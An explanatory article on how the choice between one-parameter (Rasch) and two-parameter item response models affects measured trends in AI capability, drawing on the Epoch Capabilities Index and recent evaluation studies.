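# How the Choice of Item Response Model Affects Measured Trends in AI Capability

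## How different AI tests are put on one scale

Item response models are statistical models that place test takers and test questions on a single numerical scale. They come from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who took different tests. Researchers now fit them to AI test results to compare systems that took different tests and to track progress over several years. A growth rate measured on such a scale depends on both the AI systems and the statistical model's assumptions, and it is not obvious how much each contributes.

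Researchers need a common scale because each benchmark, a set of tasks used to score AI systems, is useful for only a limited time. A benchmark saturates when the best systems come close to the maximum score, after which it no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release. Scores collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, show that none of three mathematics benchmarks spans the whole period from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to GPT-5, from August 2025. GPT-4 scored 92% on the school word problems of GSM8K, leaving almost no room for later systems to improve, and 1% on the competition problems of OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition problems and 27% on FrontierMath, a much harder set on which GPT-4o, a system from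 2024, scored 0%.

*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes the data from both AI tests and school exams as a table with a row for each test taker and a column for each question, in which most cells are empty. An item response model fills the gaps by estimating the test takers' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. As Epoch AI explained when launching its own scale, a system is rated more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark is rated harder if capable systems do badly on it. A computer can solve for both sets of numbers at once, even though each depends on the other, provided that enough systems have taken enough of the same tests.

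### The one-parameter and two-parameter formulas

An *item* is anything that receives a score, either a single question or, when only the average score is known, a whole benchmark. A system's *ability*, written θ (theta), is the number the item response model assigns to it based on its scores. An item's *difficulty*, written b, is the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of success, ignoring guessing. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so one can subtract difficulty from ability.

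The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, turns that gap into a chance of success:

P = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The S-shaped logistic curve σ is the *link function* here, the assumed curve that converts the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. P is the probability of a correct answer on a single question, or the expected share of the marks on a whole benchmark.

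The formula is simpler in logits. The *logit* of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and in the one-parameter model it equals θ − b. One more unit of ability therefore adds one logit on every item, which multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7.

The two-parameter model gives each item a second number, its *discrimination* or slope, written a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

An item's discrimination, a, measures how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. If a system's ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, its chance of success is 73% when a = 1. When a = 2, the logit doubles from 1 to 2 and the chance is 88%. If the system's ability is below the item's difficulty, higher discrimination lowers its chance of success.

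| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success, a = 1 | Chance of success, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2% |
| −1 | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 73% | 88% |
| +2 | 88% | 98% |

In the one-parameter model, two systems' log-odds of answering correctly differ by the same amount on every item. In the two-parameter model, this gap is the difference in ability multiplied by the item's slope, *a*, so it is larger on steep items than on shallow ones. The same rise in scores can therefore reflect a large or small gain in ability, depending on the item's slope.

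### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit

Neither formula determines where the scale has its zero. Both contain only the gap θ − b, so adding a constant c to every ability and every difficulty leaves all predictions alone: (θ + c) − (b + c) = θ − b. In the two-parameter model the unit is free as well. Divide every θ and every b by some number k, multiply every a by k, and k cancels:

ka(θ/k − b/k) = a(θ − b)

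A system with ability 3 has a predicted score of 73% on an item with difficulty 2 and discrimination 1. Adding 100 to both ability and difficulty gives 103 and 102, and the prediction is still 73%. Stretching the original scale twentyfold gives an ability of 60, a difficulty of 40 and a discrimination of 0.05. The prediction is again 73%, because the gap between ability and difficulty is now 20, and 0.05 × 20 is 1, the same product as before.

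These versions all fit any set of scores equally well, however large the set, so the analyst has to choose one by convention. In the one-parameter model, setting the shared discrimination to 1 makes the logit the unit, and the analyst then only has to choose the zero point.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's public capability scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind set out the method in their 2025 paper. They used average scores because they wanted to cover a wide range of tasks, and results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. The slope of a benchmark's curve reflects how much its questions differ in difficulty. If all the questions are about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a system from failing most of them to solving most of them. A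 benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a shallower curve.

The 2025 paper covers 179 systems and 38 benchmarks. It uses 1,324 scores, fewer than a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations of system and benchmark. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself and took the other results from outside sources, whose test set-ups often varied from system to system. Ho and colleagues left out any system with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They did not include release dates or training compute in the statistical model, so it does not impose any particular growth over time.

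They fitted the model by least squares. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make the squared differences between predicted and observed scores as small as possible in total. The 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes come to 255 numbers, of which convention fixes two, leaving roughly five scores for each number to be estimated. The fit also includes regularisation, a penalty that pulls estimates towards chosen values (here, zero) when data are thin. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* contains the full expression from the index's earlier least-squares method, for M systems and B benchmarks:

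sum of (predicted score − observed score)² + [0.1 / (M + 2B − 2)] × (sum of all squared slopes, difficulties and abilities)

Ho and colleagues suspect that the fit overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few systems do well on those benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where a hard benchmark and a very hard one produce similar scores.

A *reference benchmark* sets the scale's zero and unit. This is WinoGrande, a 2019 test of commonsense reasoning, with its difficulty fixed at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. Epoch AI's public index places them at 130 and 150. Percentage differences between these scores are meaningless because they depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude's on the raw scale but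 15% higher on the public one.

The index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 systems, none released before 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting the model, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. With four options, a raw 62.5% becomes 50%. Epoch AI also corrects for known errors in benchmarks. For example, an audit found faults in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, so the highest attainable score was 57%, and a raw 27% becomes about 47%. If a system has results at several settings, Epoch AI uses the highest score on each benchmark.

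Epoch AI's *Methodology* also replaces least squares with a Bayesian fit, while keeping the two-parameter formula. The Bayesian fit starts from broad prior ranges and produces a probability distribution for every ability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, justifies the change by saying that it gives better-founded estimates of uncertainty. WinoGrande no longer has a special role. Instead, the difficulties must add up to zero and the slopes must have a geometric mean of 1, and a linear conversion then puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores are fixed, so they have no margin of error, and every other system's margin measures the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

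The new fit treats each score as a draw from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and gives each benchmark its own amount of noise. Since the distribution cannot produce exact zeros or ones, Epoch AI changes scores of 0 to 0.001 and scores of 1 to 0.999. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice can affect the results.

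All of these versions assume that one number can describe a system's ability. There is decent support for this as an approximation. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between pairs from different subject categories. But the exceptions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which tests identifying where images were taken, several Claude systems scored lower than predicted and Google's Gemini systems scored higher. Changing the mix of benchmarks could therefore raise the ability estimates for one company's systems and lower them for another's, without any change in the systems.

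### What "progress doubled" requires

An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, while on an *interval* scale the sizes of the gaps are also meaningful. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) uses temperature, the standard example of an interval scale, to explain what a measure of AI capability would need. The step from 20°C to 30°C is half the step from 100°C to 120°C, and remains half after conversion to Fahrenheit. But 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because that comparison needs a true zero, which only a ratio scale such as Kelvin has.

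Saying that system A beats system B requires only an order, but saying that progress doubled requires an interval scale, because it compares the sizes of two gains. If the best systems of three successive years have abilities 1, 2 and 3, progress is steady. Squaring those numbers gives 1, 4 and 9, with gains of 3 and then 5, which looks like a speed-up. Taking their logarithms gives gains of 0.69 and then 0.41, which looks like a slowdown. The systems stay in the same order in both cases. Changing the scale's zero or unit does not affect the ratio of two gains, because an added constant drops out of every gain and a common factor cancels when one gain is divided by another.

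Raw benchmark scores do not pass this test. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) argues that speed-ups in these scores mean little unless the scores have natural units, which most lack. People disagree about whether the ECI does better. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, and a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress. This is correct within the model, in the sense that ten points add the same number of logits on a given benchmark wherever a system starts.

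Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the link function, which here is a logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit on this curve, and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three. Other curves can fit the scores just as well but would space the systems differently. Lewis considers this particular problem fairly minor, because the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the systems and the overall pattern hardly depends on the curve.

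That is reassuring about the general rise, but less so about changes in its pace. The numbers from 1 to 10 also correlate at 0.97 with their own squares, although the steps between the squares grow from 3 to 19. Lewis's more serious objection is to the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from a shift and a stretch. Without that assumption, the scores determine little more than the order of the systems.

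The slopes matter at least as much. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When a system's ability rises from 145 to 150, its expected score goes from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. An analyst who assumed that ARC-AGI had WeirdML's slope of 0.08 would interpret the rise in the ARC-AGI score as an ability gain of about 13 points instead of 5.

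Errors of that kind would distort a trend little if steep and shallow benchmarks were spread evenly over the years. If the steep ones came late, the same analyst would see a speed-up that, under the two-parameter model, is due to the benchmarks' slopes. Ho and colleagues found that growth nearly doubled from the spring of 2024, using a model with a separate slope for each benchmark and a logistic curve for all of them. The same scores might show a different trend under another model.

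## Choosing and fitting a one-parameter or two-parameter model

Giving every item its own slope changes how much each answer counts towards a system's estimated ability and what a unit of ability means. The analyst must estimate these slopes from the same scores as the model's other parameters, and most AI evaluations cover far fewer systems than a school exam has pupils.

### How each model weighs the answers

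Take one system and a set of questions, with x = 1 for a correct answer and x = 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying the two-parameter probabilities of all its answers together and rearranging gives

e^(θ · Σax) × e^(−Σabx) / Π(1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

where Σ adds and Π multiplies over the questions. The answers and the ability θ occur together only in the first factor, through Σax. This sum counts the correct answers, each weighted by its question's slope. Once an analyst knows the slopes, the difficulties and this sum, the rest of the answer pattern adds nothing to the estimate of ability, and statisticians therefore call the sum a *sufficient statistic*. In the one-parameter model every slope is 1, so the sufficient statistic is the plain number of correct answers. In both models the most likely ability is the value of θ at which the expected sum, ΣaP, equals the observed one.

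Suppose five questions all have difficulty 0. The first two have a slope of 2 and the other three a slope of 0.5. System X solves only the first two, and system Y solves only the last three.

| System | Correct answers | Ability, one-parameter | Weighted sum | Ability, two-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | −0.41 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Y | 3 | 0.41 | 1.5 | −0.64 |

Y ranks higher under the one-parameter model and X under the two-parameter model. Changing the questions' difficulties would change the abilities in the table but not either ranking, because the expected sum always rises with θ. Among systems that took the same questions, the one with the higher sum gets the higher ability. A correct answer to a hard question therefore earns the same credit as one to an easy question with the same slope.

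Something similar can happen with real systems. A summary of a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026) describes two systems that answered 245 and 247 of 337 questions correctly, yet had estimated abilities almost one standard deviation apart. In a one-parameter model with equally hard questions, two more correct answers would have moved the estimate by about 0.03 logits. Gaps like this are unusual when every system takes every question. The number of correct answers then typically correlates above 0.9 with the two-parameter ability, according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*.

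Weighting questions by slope is justified on the grounds that steep questions carry more information. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) chooses questions by their Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an answer pins down ability. In the two-parameter model it equals a²P(1 − P), which peaks at a²/4 when the system's chance of success is 50%. At that peak, a question with a slope of 2 provides 1 unit of information, 16 times as much as a question with a slope of 0.5. For a system of ability 0, the two steep questions in the example supply 91% of the information in the test. They will dominate the result even if the analyst has the slopes wrong.

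The weighting rule is exact for right-or-wrong answers. The least-squares fit that Epoch AI formerly used for the ECI instead weights each benchmark by aP(1 − P) when estimating a system's ability, where a is the benchmark's slope and P is the system's expected score. A benchmark on which the system should score 95% gets about a fifth of the weight of an equally steep one on which it should score 50%.

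### The Rasch argument for a common unit

Supporters of the one-parameter model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, favor it because it allows comparisons that meet a requirement the Rasch tradition calls *specific objectivity*. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), a physics education paper, describes this as the requirement that a comparison of two students not depend on which questions they answered, and that a comparison of two questions not depend on which students answered them.

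The one-parameter formula meets both conditions because the logit is ability minus difficulty and a gain in ability adds the same log-odds on every item. Lewis compares this to chess Elo ratings, where 100 extra points raise the log-odds of winning by the same amount (about 0.58 logits) against any opponent.

Unequal slopes violate both halves of the requirement. The comparison between systems depends on the question, since in the five-question example a rise in ability from 0 to 1 adds 2 logits on the steep questions and half a logit on the shallow ones. The comparison between questions also depends on the system. A system with ability 1 has an 88% chance on a steep question and 62% on a shallow one, while a system with ability −1 has 12% and 38%, so the steep question is the easier of the two for strong systems and the harder for weak ones. In Lewis's account, the shared slope is the unit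 of the one-parameter scale, so an analyst who gives the questions separate slopes accepts that they measure ability in different units.

There is a practical benefit too. Suppose a system has solved exactly one of two questions. Under the one-parameter model, the chance that it solved the first is

e^(−b₁) / (e^(−b₁) + e^(−b₂))

Ability does not appear in this expression, so an analyst can compare the two difficulties without knowing or assuming anything about the systems. If the slopes are unequal, a term (a₁ − a₂)θ remains and the comparison depends on ability. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* concludes from the equal-slope case that ability estimates from a well-fitting Rasch test stay robust when the whole population's ability shifts. The ability of AI systems shifts in this way every year.

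When data do not fit the Rasch model, Rasch's followers revise the test rather than the model. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies this tradition to the evaluation of language models, with hate speech as its subject. It requires researchers to state explicitly at the start what property they want to measure and how it varies from low to high. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab calls the Rasch approach prescriptive and general item response theory descriptive. AI researchers who combine existing benchmarks can seldom follow the Rasch approach because they did not write the questions. They can discard items that do not fit, but then the scale covers a narrower set of tasks.

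Lewis accepts the Rasch argument about units but disputes its importance. Even if researchers managed to assemble benchmarks with nearly identical slopes and refitted the ECI as a one-parameter model, equal steps on its scale would be equal steps in the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. Capability could rise with those log-odds along a curve of any shape. Lewis gives the example that strength at answering maths questions is a different quantity from strength at mathematics. Mokken scaling, a non-parametric method at the other extreme, drops the assumption of a shared curve shape. Researchers can apply it to more of the data, but it gives only an order. Lewis places the two-parameter model between the two and thinks it has the problems of both, because its scale measures a slope-weighted tendency to answer correctly.

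The psychometrician Joel Michell goes further than Lewis and points out a paradox in the Rasch unit. If, on every item, all systems above a threshold succeeded and all those below it failed, measurement would be perfect, but the answers would reveal only the systems' order and not the intervals between them. Lewis tentatively answers that smooth curves are more informative than sharp thresholds, because a probability of success carries more information than a single yes or no. This answer works only if the randomness in a system's responses reflects its ability rather than noise.

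One reader of the essay defended such scales on other grounds, noting that thermometers based on different physical properties also disagree between the points where their makers force them to match. The reader added that scientists deal with this by testing whether a measure predicts an outcome they care about. Another reader argued that steady gains on such a scale are exponential improvement expressed in other units. Each added unit of ability does multiply the odds of a correct answer by a constant, but this doesn't establish how odds on benchmark questions relate to capability.

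Lewis's objection about the wrong quantity applies to both models, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. The Rasch argument is a reason to choose the one-parameter model, but only if the items really have equal slopes. If two questions have slopes of 0.5 and 2, a gain in ability adds four times as much to the log-odds of a correct answer on the second as on the first, even if we fit a one-parameter model to both.

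### Which AI evaluations use which model

Most evaluations that use two parameters do so because their items visibly differ in slope. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) treats harmful prompts as items and safe responses as correct answers. The fitted slopes vary about tenfold within each of its eight benchmarks, and statistical tests reject equal slopes on all eight. By a standard criterion, a three-parameter model (3PL), which adds a guessing parameter, improved the fit on only one benchmark, and a fourth parameter for careless slips improved it on none.

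Hofmann and colleagues chose the two-parameter model partly to protect against faulty questions. They found that many low-slope questions have wrong answer keys, and the model automatically gives low-slope questions less weight. They fitted the model to results from 102 language models, separately for each of six benchmarks, after finding that a single scale across all six worked worse. To check validity, they used a system's performance on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same capability. With ten questions per benchmark, the average error was 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an existing method of choosing questions. This comparison tests their whole procedure, including its choice of questions for each system, so it is weak evidence about the effect of separate slopes alone.

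Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) give a related reason in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. They want questions that separate systems well to count for more, and questions whose answers have leaked into training data to count for less.

Researchers use the one-parameter model when they need question difficulty to cancel out, or when they have too few systems to fit a model with more parameters. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares how well language models answer questions about a culture in its local language and in others. It assumes that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty, so the difficulty cancels out when it compares one system's ability in two languages. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) had only 15 systems and kept the one-parameter model after a two-parameter fit failed. *Ranking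 Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) provides software for one-, two- and three-parameter models, but uses the abilities mainly to rank systems, which depends less on the unit of the ability scale.

METR, a research organisation that compares AI systems with human workers on timed tasks, bases each item's difficulty on the time people need for the task. It then fits a slope for each AI system instead of each item, so its model is neither a standard one-parameter nor a standard two-parameter model. Lewis suggests that the systems' slopes differ so little that a single shared slope might work as well.

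Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, fitted both the one-parameter and two-parameter models to the same data. They gave 315 harmful requests in ten languages to 61 configurations of 16 AI systems, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million responses. A refusal counted as a correct answer. They compared the two models by AIC and BIC, which favor close fit and penalize each parameter. Lower values are better.

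| | One-parameter | Two-parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −300,178 | −285,081 |
| AIC | 608,648 | 579,085 |
| BIC | 660,308 | 634,670 |

Separate slopes add 315 parameters, one for each request. These parameters add a penalty of 630 points to AIC and about 4,600 to BIC, but the closer fit lowers both by about 30,200 points. The estimated slopes range from 0.27 to 8.11, with a mean of 2.72. Both criteria treat the responses as independent, although they come from only 16 underlying systems, so the margin looks more decisive than it is. Even so, a margin this large would be hard to explain if the slopes were equal.

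The abilities from the two models still correlated at 0.977, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rankings are robust to the choice of model. Both results can hold because AIC and BIC measure how well a model predicts individual responses, while an ability estimate averages over hundreds of requests, which cancels much of the difference in weighting. Even so, a correlation of 0.977 leaves a typical discrepancy of about a fifth of a standard deviation after the best linear conversion between the two scales. That matters little when comparing the strongest and weakest systems, but it could exceed the gap between two neighbouring systems or distort the size of a year's gain.

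A better fit on one dataset also does not guarantee that the slopes will hold elsewhere. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted models to MGSM, which contains school maths problems in several languages, and to translated versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects. Within a language, two parameters fitted better than one. On the English maths problems, the negative log-likelihood per answer (lower is better) fell from 0.420 to 0.383, and adding a third parameter lowered it only to 0.381. But the one-parameter results carried over between languages on both benchmarks, while the two- and three-parameter results did not carry over on MMLU. When the researchers refitted the models on 80% of the systems and predicted the rest, the one-parameter errors hardly changed, and the other two models kept a large positive bias on MMLU. An analyst who plans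 to reuse item parameters in a new setting therefore has a reason to consider the simpler model even when AIC favours a more complex one.

### Methods of estimation

The most direct method is *joint likelihood*, which treats every ability, difficulty and slope as unknown and searches for the combination of values that makes the observed answers most probable. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fit the two-parameter model this way. They update the abilities with the items held fixed, then update the items with the abilities held fixed, and rescale everything after each round to keep the scale's zero and unit constant. Because the formula multiplies two unknowns, slope and ability, the search can stop at a solution that is not the best overall. Joint likelihood also gives no finite ability estimate for a system that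 gets every question right, since a higher ability always makes a perfect score more probable.

In *marginal likelihood* estimation, the analyst assumes a distribution for the abilities, usually a bell curve, and averages over it. This removes the individual abilities from the calculation, so the analyst can estimate the item parameters first and the abilities afterwards. A bell curve is a reasonable assumption for a large group of pupils, but AI systems come in families and generations, so their abilities may form clusters.

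Marginal likelihood estimation can also fail on large benchmarks. Qu and colleagues tried mirt, a standard program for this method, on results for 2,211 language models. It worked on suites of 541 and 756 questions but failed to converge on four larger ones, with 1,192 to 12,032 questions. They attribute the failures to badly conditioned data, such as questions that nearly every system gets right or wrong. Their own joint method worked on all six suites and ran 41 to 86 times faster than the quickest alternative.

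Researchers compute Bayesian fits, such as the ECI's current one, in different ways. Hofmann and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a long series of plausible values for every parameter and so shows how uncertain each one is. *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) describes the most accurate Bayesian methods as prohibitively slow and proposes variational inference instead, which replaces the exact distribution with a simpler one adjusted to match it as closely as possible. Zhang and colleagues fitted their guardrail model this way. But Qu and colleagues found py-irt, a variational program, substantially less accurate than the other methods in simulations and left it out of their tests on real benchmarks.

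Qu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so a broader comparison is stronger evidence. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated answers under three item response models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. Because they knew the true values, they could check the estimates from four methods: marginal likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network estimator. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could produce unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few systems or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. An evaluation with a dozen systems and thousands of questions risks both problems. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025)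 fitted a neural estimator to just 12 language models on 11 benchmarks.

The number of systems matters because an analyst with 15 systems has to estimate each question's slope from only 15 results, however many questions there are. Takayama and Shimizu note that asking a system the same question repeatedly reduces the noise in its answer but does not add an independent test taker. In human testing, the usual recommendation for a stable two-parameter fit is at least 200 test takers, according to *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. Few AI evaluations reach that number, and the 61 configurations in the guardrail study are variants of only 16 systems.

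Ability estimates can be more stable than slope estimates. When Zhang and colleagues refitted their model with one configuration of each of the 16 systems, the ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.993). The ability estimates changed by 0.584 on average, but the ordinary correlation between the old and new estimates was 0.999, so nearly all of the change came from a different zero or unit on the scale.

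Takayama and Shimizu fit one two-parameter model to both ordinary right-or-wrong results and the answer-option probabilities available from some language models. A probability of 0.9 on the correct option is more informative than a result of "correct" alone. In simulations, adding systems with probabilities improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding systems with right-or-wrong results. When both kinds of data had equal weight, adding right-or-wrong results to an already precise set of probabilities could even increase the error.

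### Regularised slopes

Regularisation allows a compromise between one slope for all items and a free slope for each. It penalises slopes for differing from a chosen value, so that only items with plenty of data depart far from it. If the chosen value is 1, a very strong penalty turns the two-parameter model into the one-parameter model, and a very weak one leaves it unchanged.

If the penalty's target is zero, strengthening it pushes items towards measuring nothing, because an item with a slope of zero has the same expected score for every system. The ECI's earlier least-squares fit had this target, but its penalty was weak. With the data of the 2025 paper, a slope of 2 added about 0.0016 to the quantity that the fit minimised, as much as missing a single benchmark score by four percentage points. Lewis thought a penalty this mild was unlikely to matter much, but also saw little theoretical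 reason for the target. In a rough analysis, Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty. Lowering a slope also widens the ability gaps measured with it, by a quarter if the penalty reduces a slope of 2 to 1.6.

The form of the penalty matters as well as its target. A penalty on the squared distance from 1 is four times as large for a slope of 2 as for a slope of 0.5, although 2 is double the target and 0.5 is half of it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses a log-normal prior, which works with the logarithm of the slope and so rules out negative slopes. Such a prior treats doubling and halving alike when it is centred at 1. Hofmann and colleagues use hierarchical priors, which pull the slopes towards a typical value estimated from all the items together.

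Regularisation helps most with the steepest items, which also carry the most weight. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this by splitting its AI systems at random into two halves, fitting each half separately, and checking whether the 25 steepest items in one half were also steep in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, these items kept only 28% of their fitted slope without regularising priors and 68% with them. On HarmBench, a similar set, they kept 38% and 76%. The unregularised fit therefore gave the most weight to items whose apparent steepness was largely due to chance.

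Penalizing the slopes may not be enough to make a two-parameter model usable. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* reports a two-parameter fit to 15 systems that used a penalty to pull the slopes towards 1 and still had not converged after two million function evaluations. The penalty kept the slopes in a reasonable range, with a mean of 0.67 and a maximum of 1.70, but it did not apply to the abilities, which spread from −15.9 to 11.1, or the difficulties, which spread from −31.9 to 25.2. The ranking of systems still correlated at 0.986 with the one-parameter ranking, so comparing the rankings alone would have given little warning that the distances between systems had become meaningless.

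## Checking whether items share one discrimination

To check whether items share one slope, an analyst can plot the data, compare the two models, refit them on separate groups of systems, and look for a link between an item's slope and its difficulty or release date.

### Plotting success against ability

For each item, the analyst sorts the systems by ability, divides them into groups of similar ability, and plots the logit of each group's success rate against ability. If the one-parameter model is right, the points for each item lie near a straight line, and the lines for different items are parallel. If the lines are straight but not parallel, the two-parameter model is needed, and if they are curved, neither model fits. The abilities should be estimated from the other items, because including an item in the estimate makes it appear to separate the systems better than it does.

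These plots are coarse because dividing 192 systems into eight groups leaves 24 in each. A success rate of 50% in such a group has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, or 0.4 logits, so only large differences in slope will be visible on a single item.

Another check is to plot estimated ability against the plain average score. Takayama and Shimizu did this for high school government and politics, the subject with the steepest questions on average in their analysis of MMLU. The systems fell on two branches that followed model families, so systems with the same average had different estimated abilities. The branches show that the families did well on questions with different estimated slopes. They nearly merged when Takayama and Shimizu weighted each question by its slope, but this isn't evidence for the two-parameter model, because that model ties ability to the weighted average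 by construction.

### Comparing the two models

The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from giving each item its own slope. If the slopes are equal and there are enough independent systems, the statistic averages about one point per extra slope. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published in August 2026, applied this test to 192 chat systems on eight benchmarks, which measure refusal of harmful requests, excessive refusal of harmless ones, handling of harm that depends on context, and truthfulness. The analysis kept 5,067 items, with one response from each system to each item. The test rejected equal slopes on every benchmark, with p below 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

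However, BIC was lower for the one-parameter model on seven of the eight. The results differ because the likelihood-ratio test checks only whether the slopes differ by more than chance would explain, while BIC also adds a penalty for each extra slope. With about 170 systems, that penalty is roughly 5.1 points per slope, compared with 2 for AIC. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, each extra slope improved the fit by about 2.6 points on average, which is enough to lower AIC but not BIC. The researchers attribute the BIC result to its heavy penalty, which is fair, but a slope estimated from 170 systems can also add more noise than it removes.

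To check whether items share one discrimination, the analyst can hide some responses, fit the one-parameter and two-parameter models to the rest, and compare the probabilities that the models give to the hidden responses. In-sample fit cannot settle the question, because the two-parameter model contains the one-parameter model as a special case and should never fit worse. As expected, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* found a better two-parameter fit in all 53 of its datasets.

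Whether items appear to share one discrimination depends heavily on the number of test takers. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) used only nine AI systems. Richer models fitted its data better, but the one-parameter model predicted held-out results best in three of four categories. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) treats children as test takers and words as items, and the two-parameter model performed best in every language.

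### Refitting on separate halves of the systems

A further check is to split the systems at random, fit the model to each half separately and compare the slopes. The steepest items need the most scrutiny because the largest estimates are the most likely to be inflated by chance. If every system above some ability level answers an item correctly and every system below it answers incorrectly, the likelihood keeps rising as the slope grows, so the slope has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate.

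As described earlier, the AdvBench items with the steepest slopes in one half of the data in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* kept only 28% of their slope in the other half without regularisation, and 68% with it. Noise probably also exaggerates the tenfold range of slopes within each benchmark, because the highest and lowest of several hundred noisy estimates lie further apart than the highest and lowest true values.

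Noise explains only part of the variation. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* split 102 systems into halves of 51 and found an average rank correlation of 0.61 between the two sets of slopes for questions in the same language. Between two language versions of the same questions, the correlation was about 0.10. By a standard correction for sample size, slopes from all 102 systems should have a reliability of about 0.76, so noise alone would not produce a correlation that low. The slope seems to depend more on a question's wording, or on how well the systems handle the language, than on the underlying problem.

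This helps explain why the two-parameter results did not carry over between languages on MMLU. The researchers chose the most informative half of the questions in one language and used them to rank new systems in another. Rankings from a one-parameter selection correlated at 0.877 with those from the full test, and rankings from a two-parameter selection at 0.777. Most of this drop remained when they used only the difficulties from the two-parameter fit (0.795), so unstable slopes can also make the difficulties estimated with them less accurate.

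To check whether items behave differently as AI advances, the analyst has to split the systems by date, because random halves contain the same mix of old and new systems. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to 1,000 open-weight systems on all 14,042 MMLU questions. Difficulties estimated from two random halves correlated at 0.992. Difficulties estimated from 99 early systems and 606 more recent ones correlated at 0.832, whereas sampling noise alone would have given 0.967. Leaked answers may account for part of the gap. Paquin and Jain report this comparison only for difficulties, but it is at least as important for slopes, which are usually harder to estimate.

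### Plotting slope against difficulty and release date

Unequal slopes distort a trend mainly when the steep items are mostly hard or recent, and newer benchmarks in the Epoch index tend to be steeper. The analyst should therefore plot the logarithm of each slope against difficulty and against release date.

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* also measures growth, in this case in children's vocabulary. It found small to modest correlations between slope and difficulty. The two-parameter model predicted better than the equal-slope model, but the main results were the same under both. Rejecting equal slopes therefore does not by itself overturn a conclusion about growth. The researchers also compared the age at which children learn each word under the two models. Ages do not depend on the unit of ability, which can change when slopes are allowed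 to differ.

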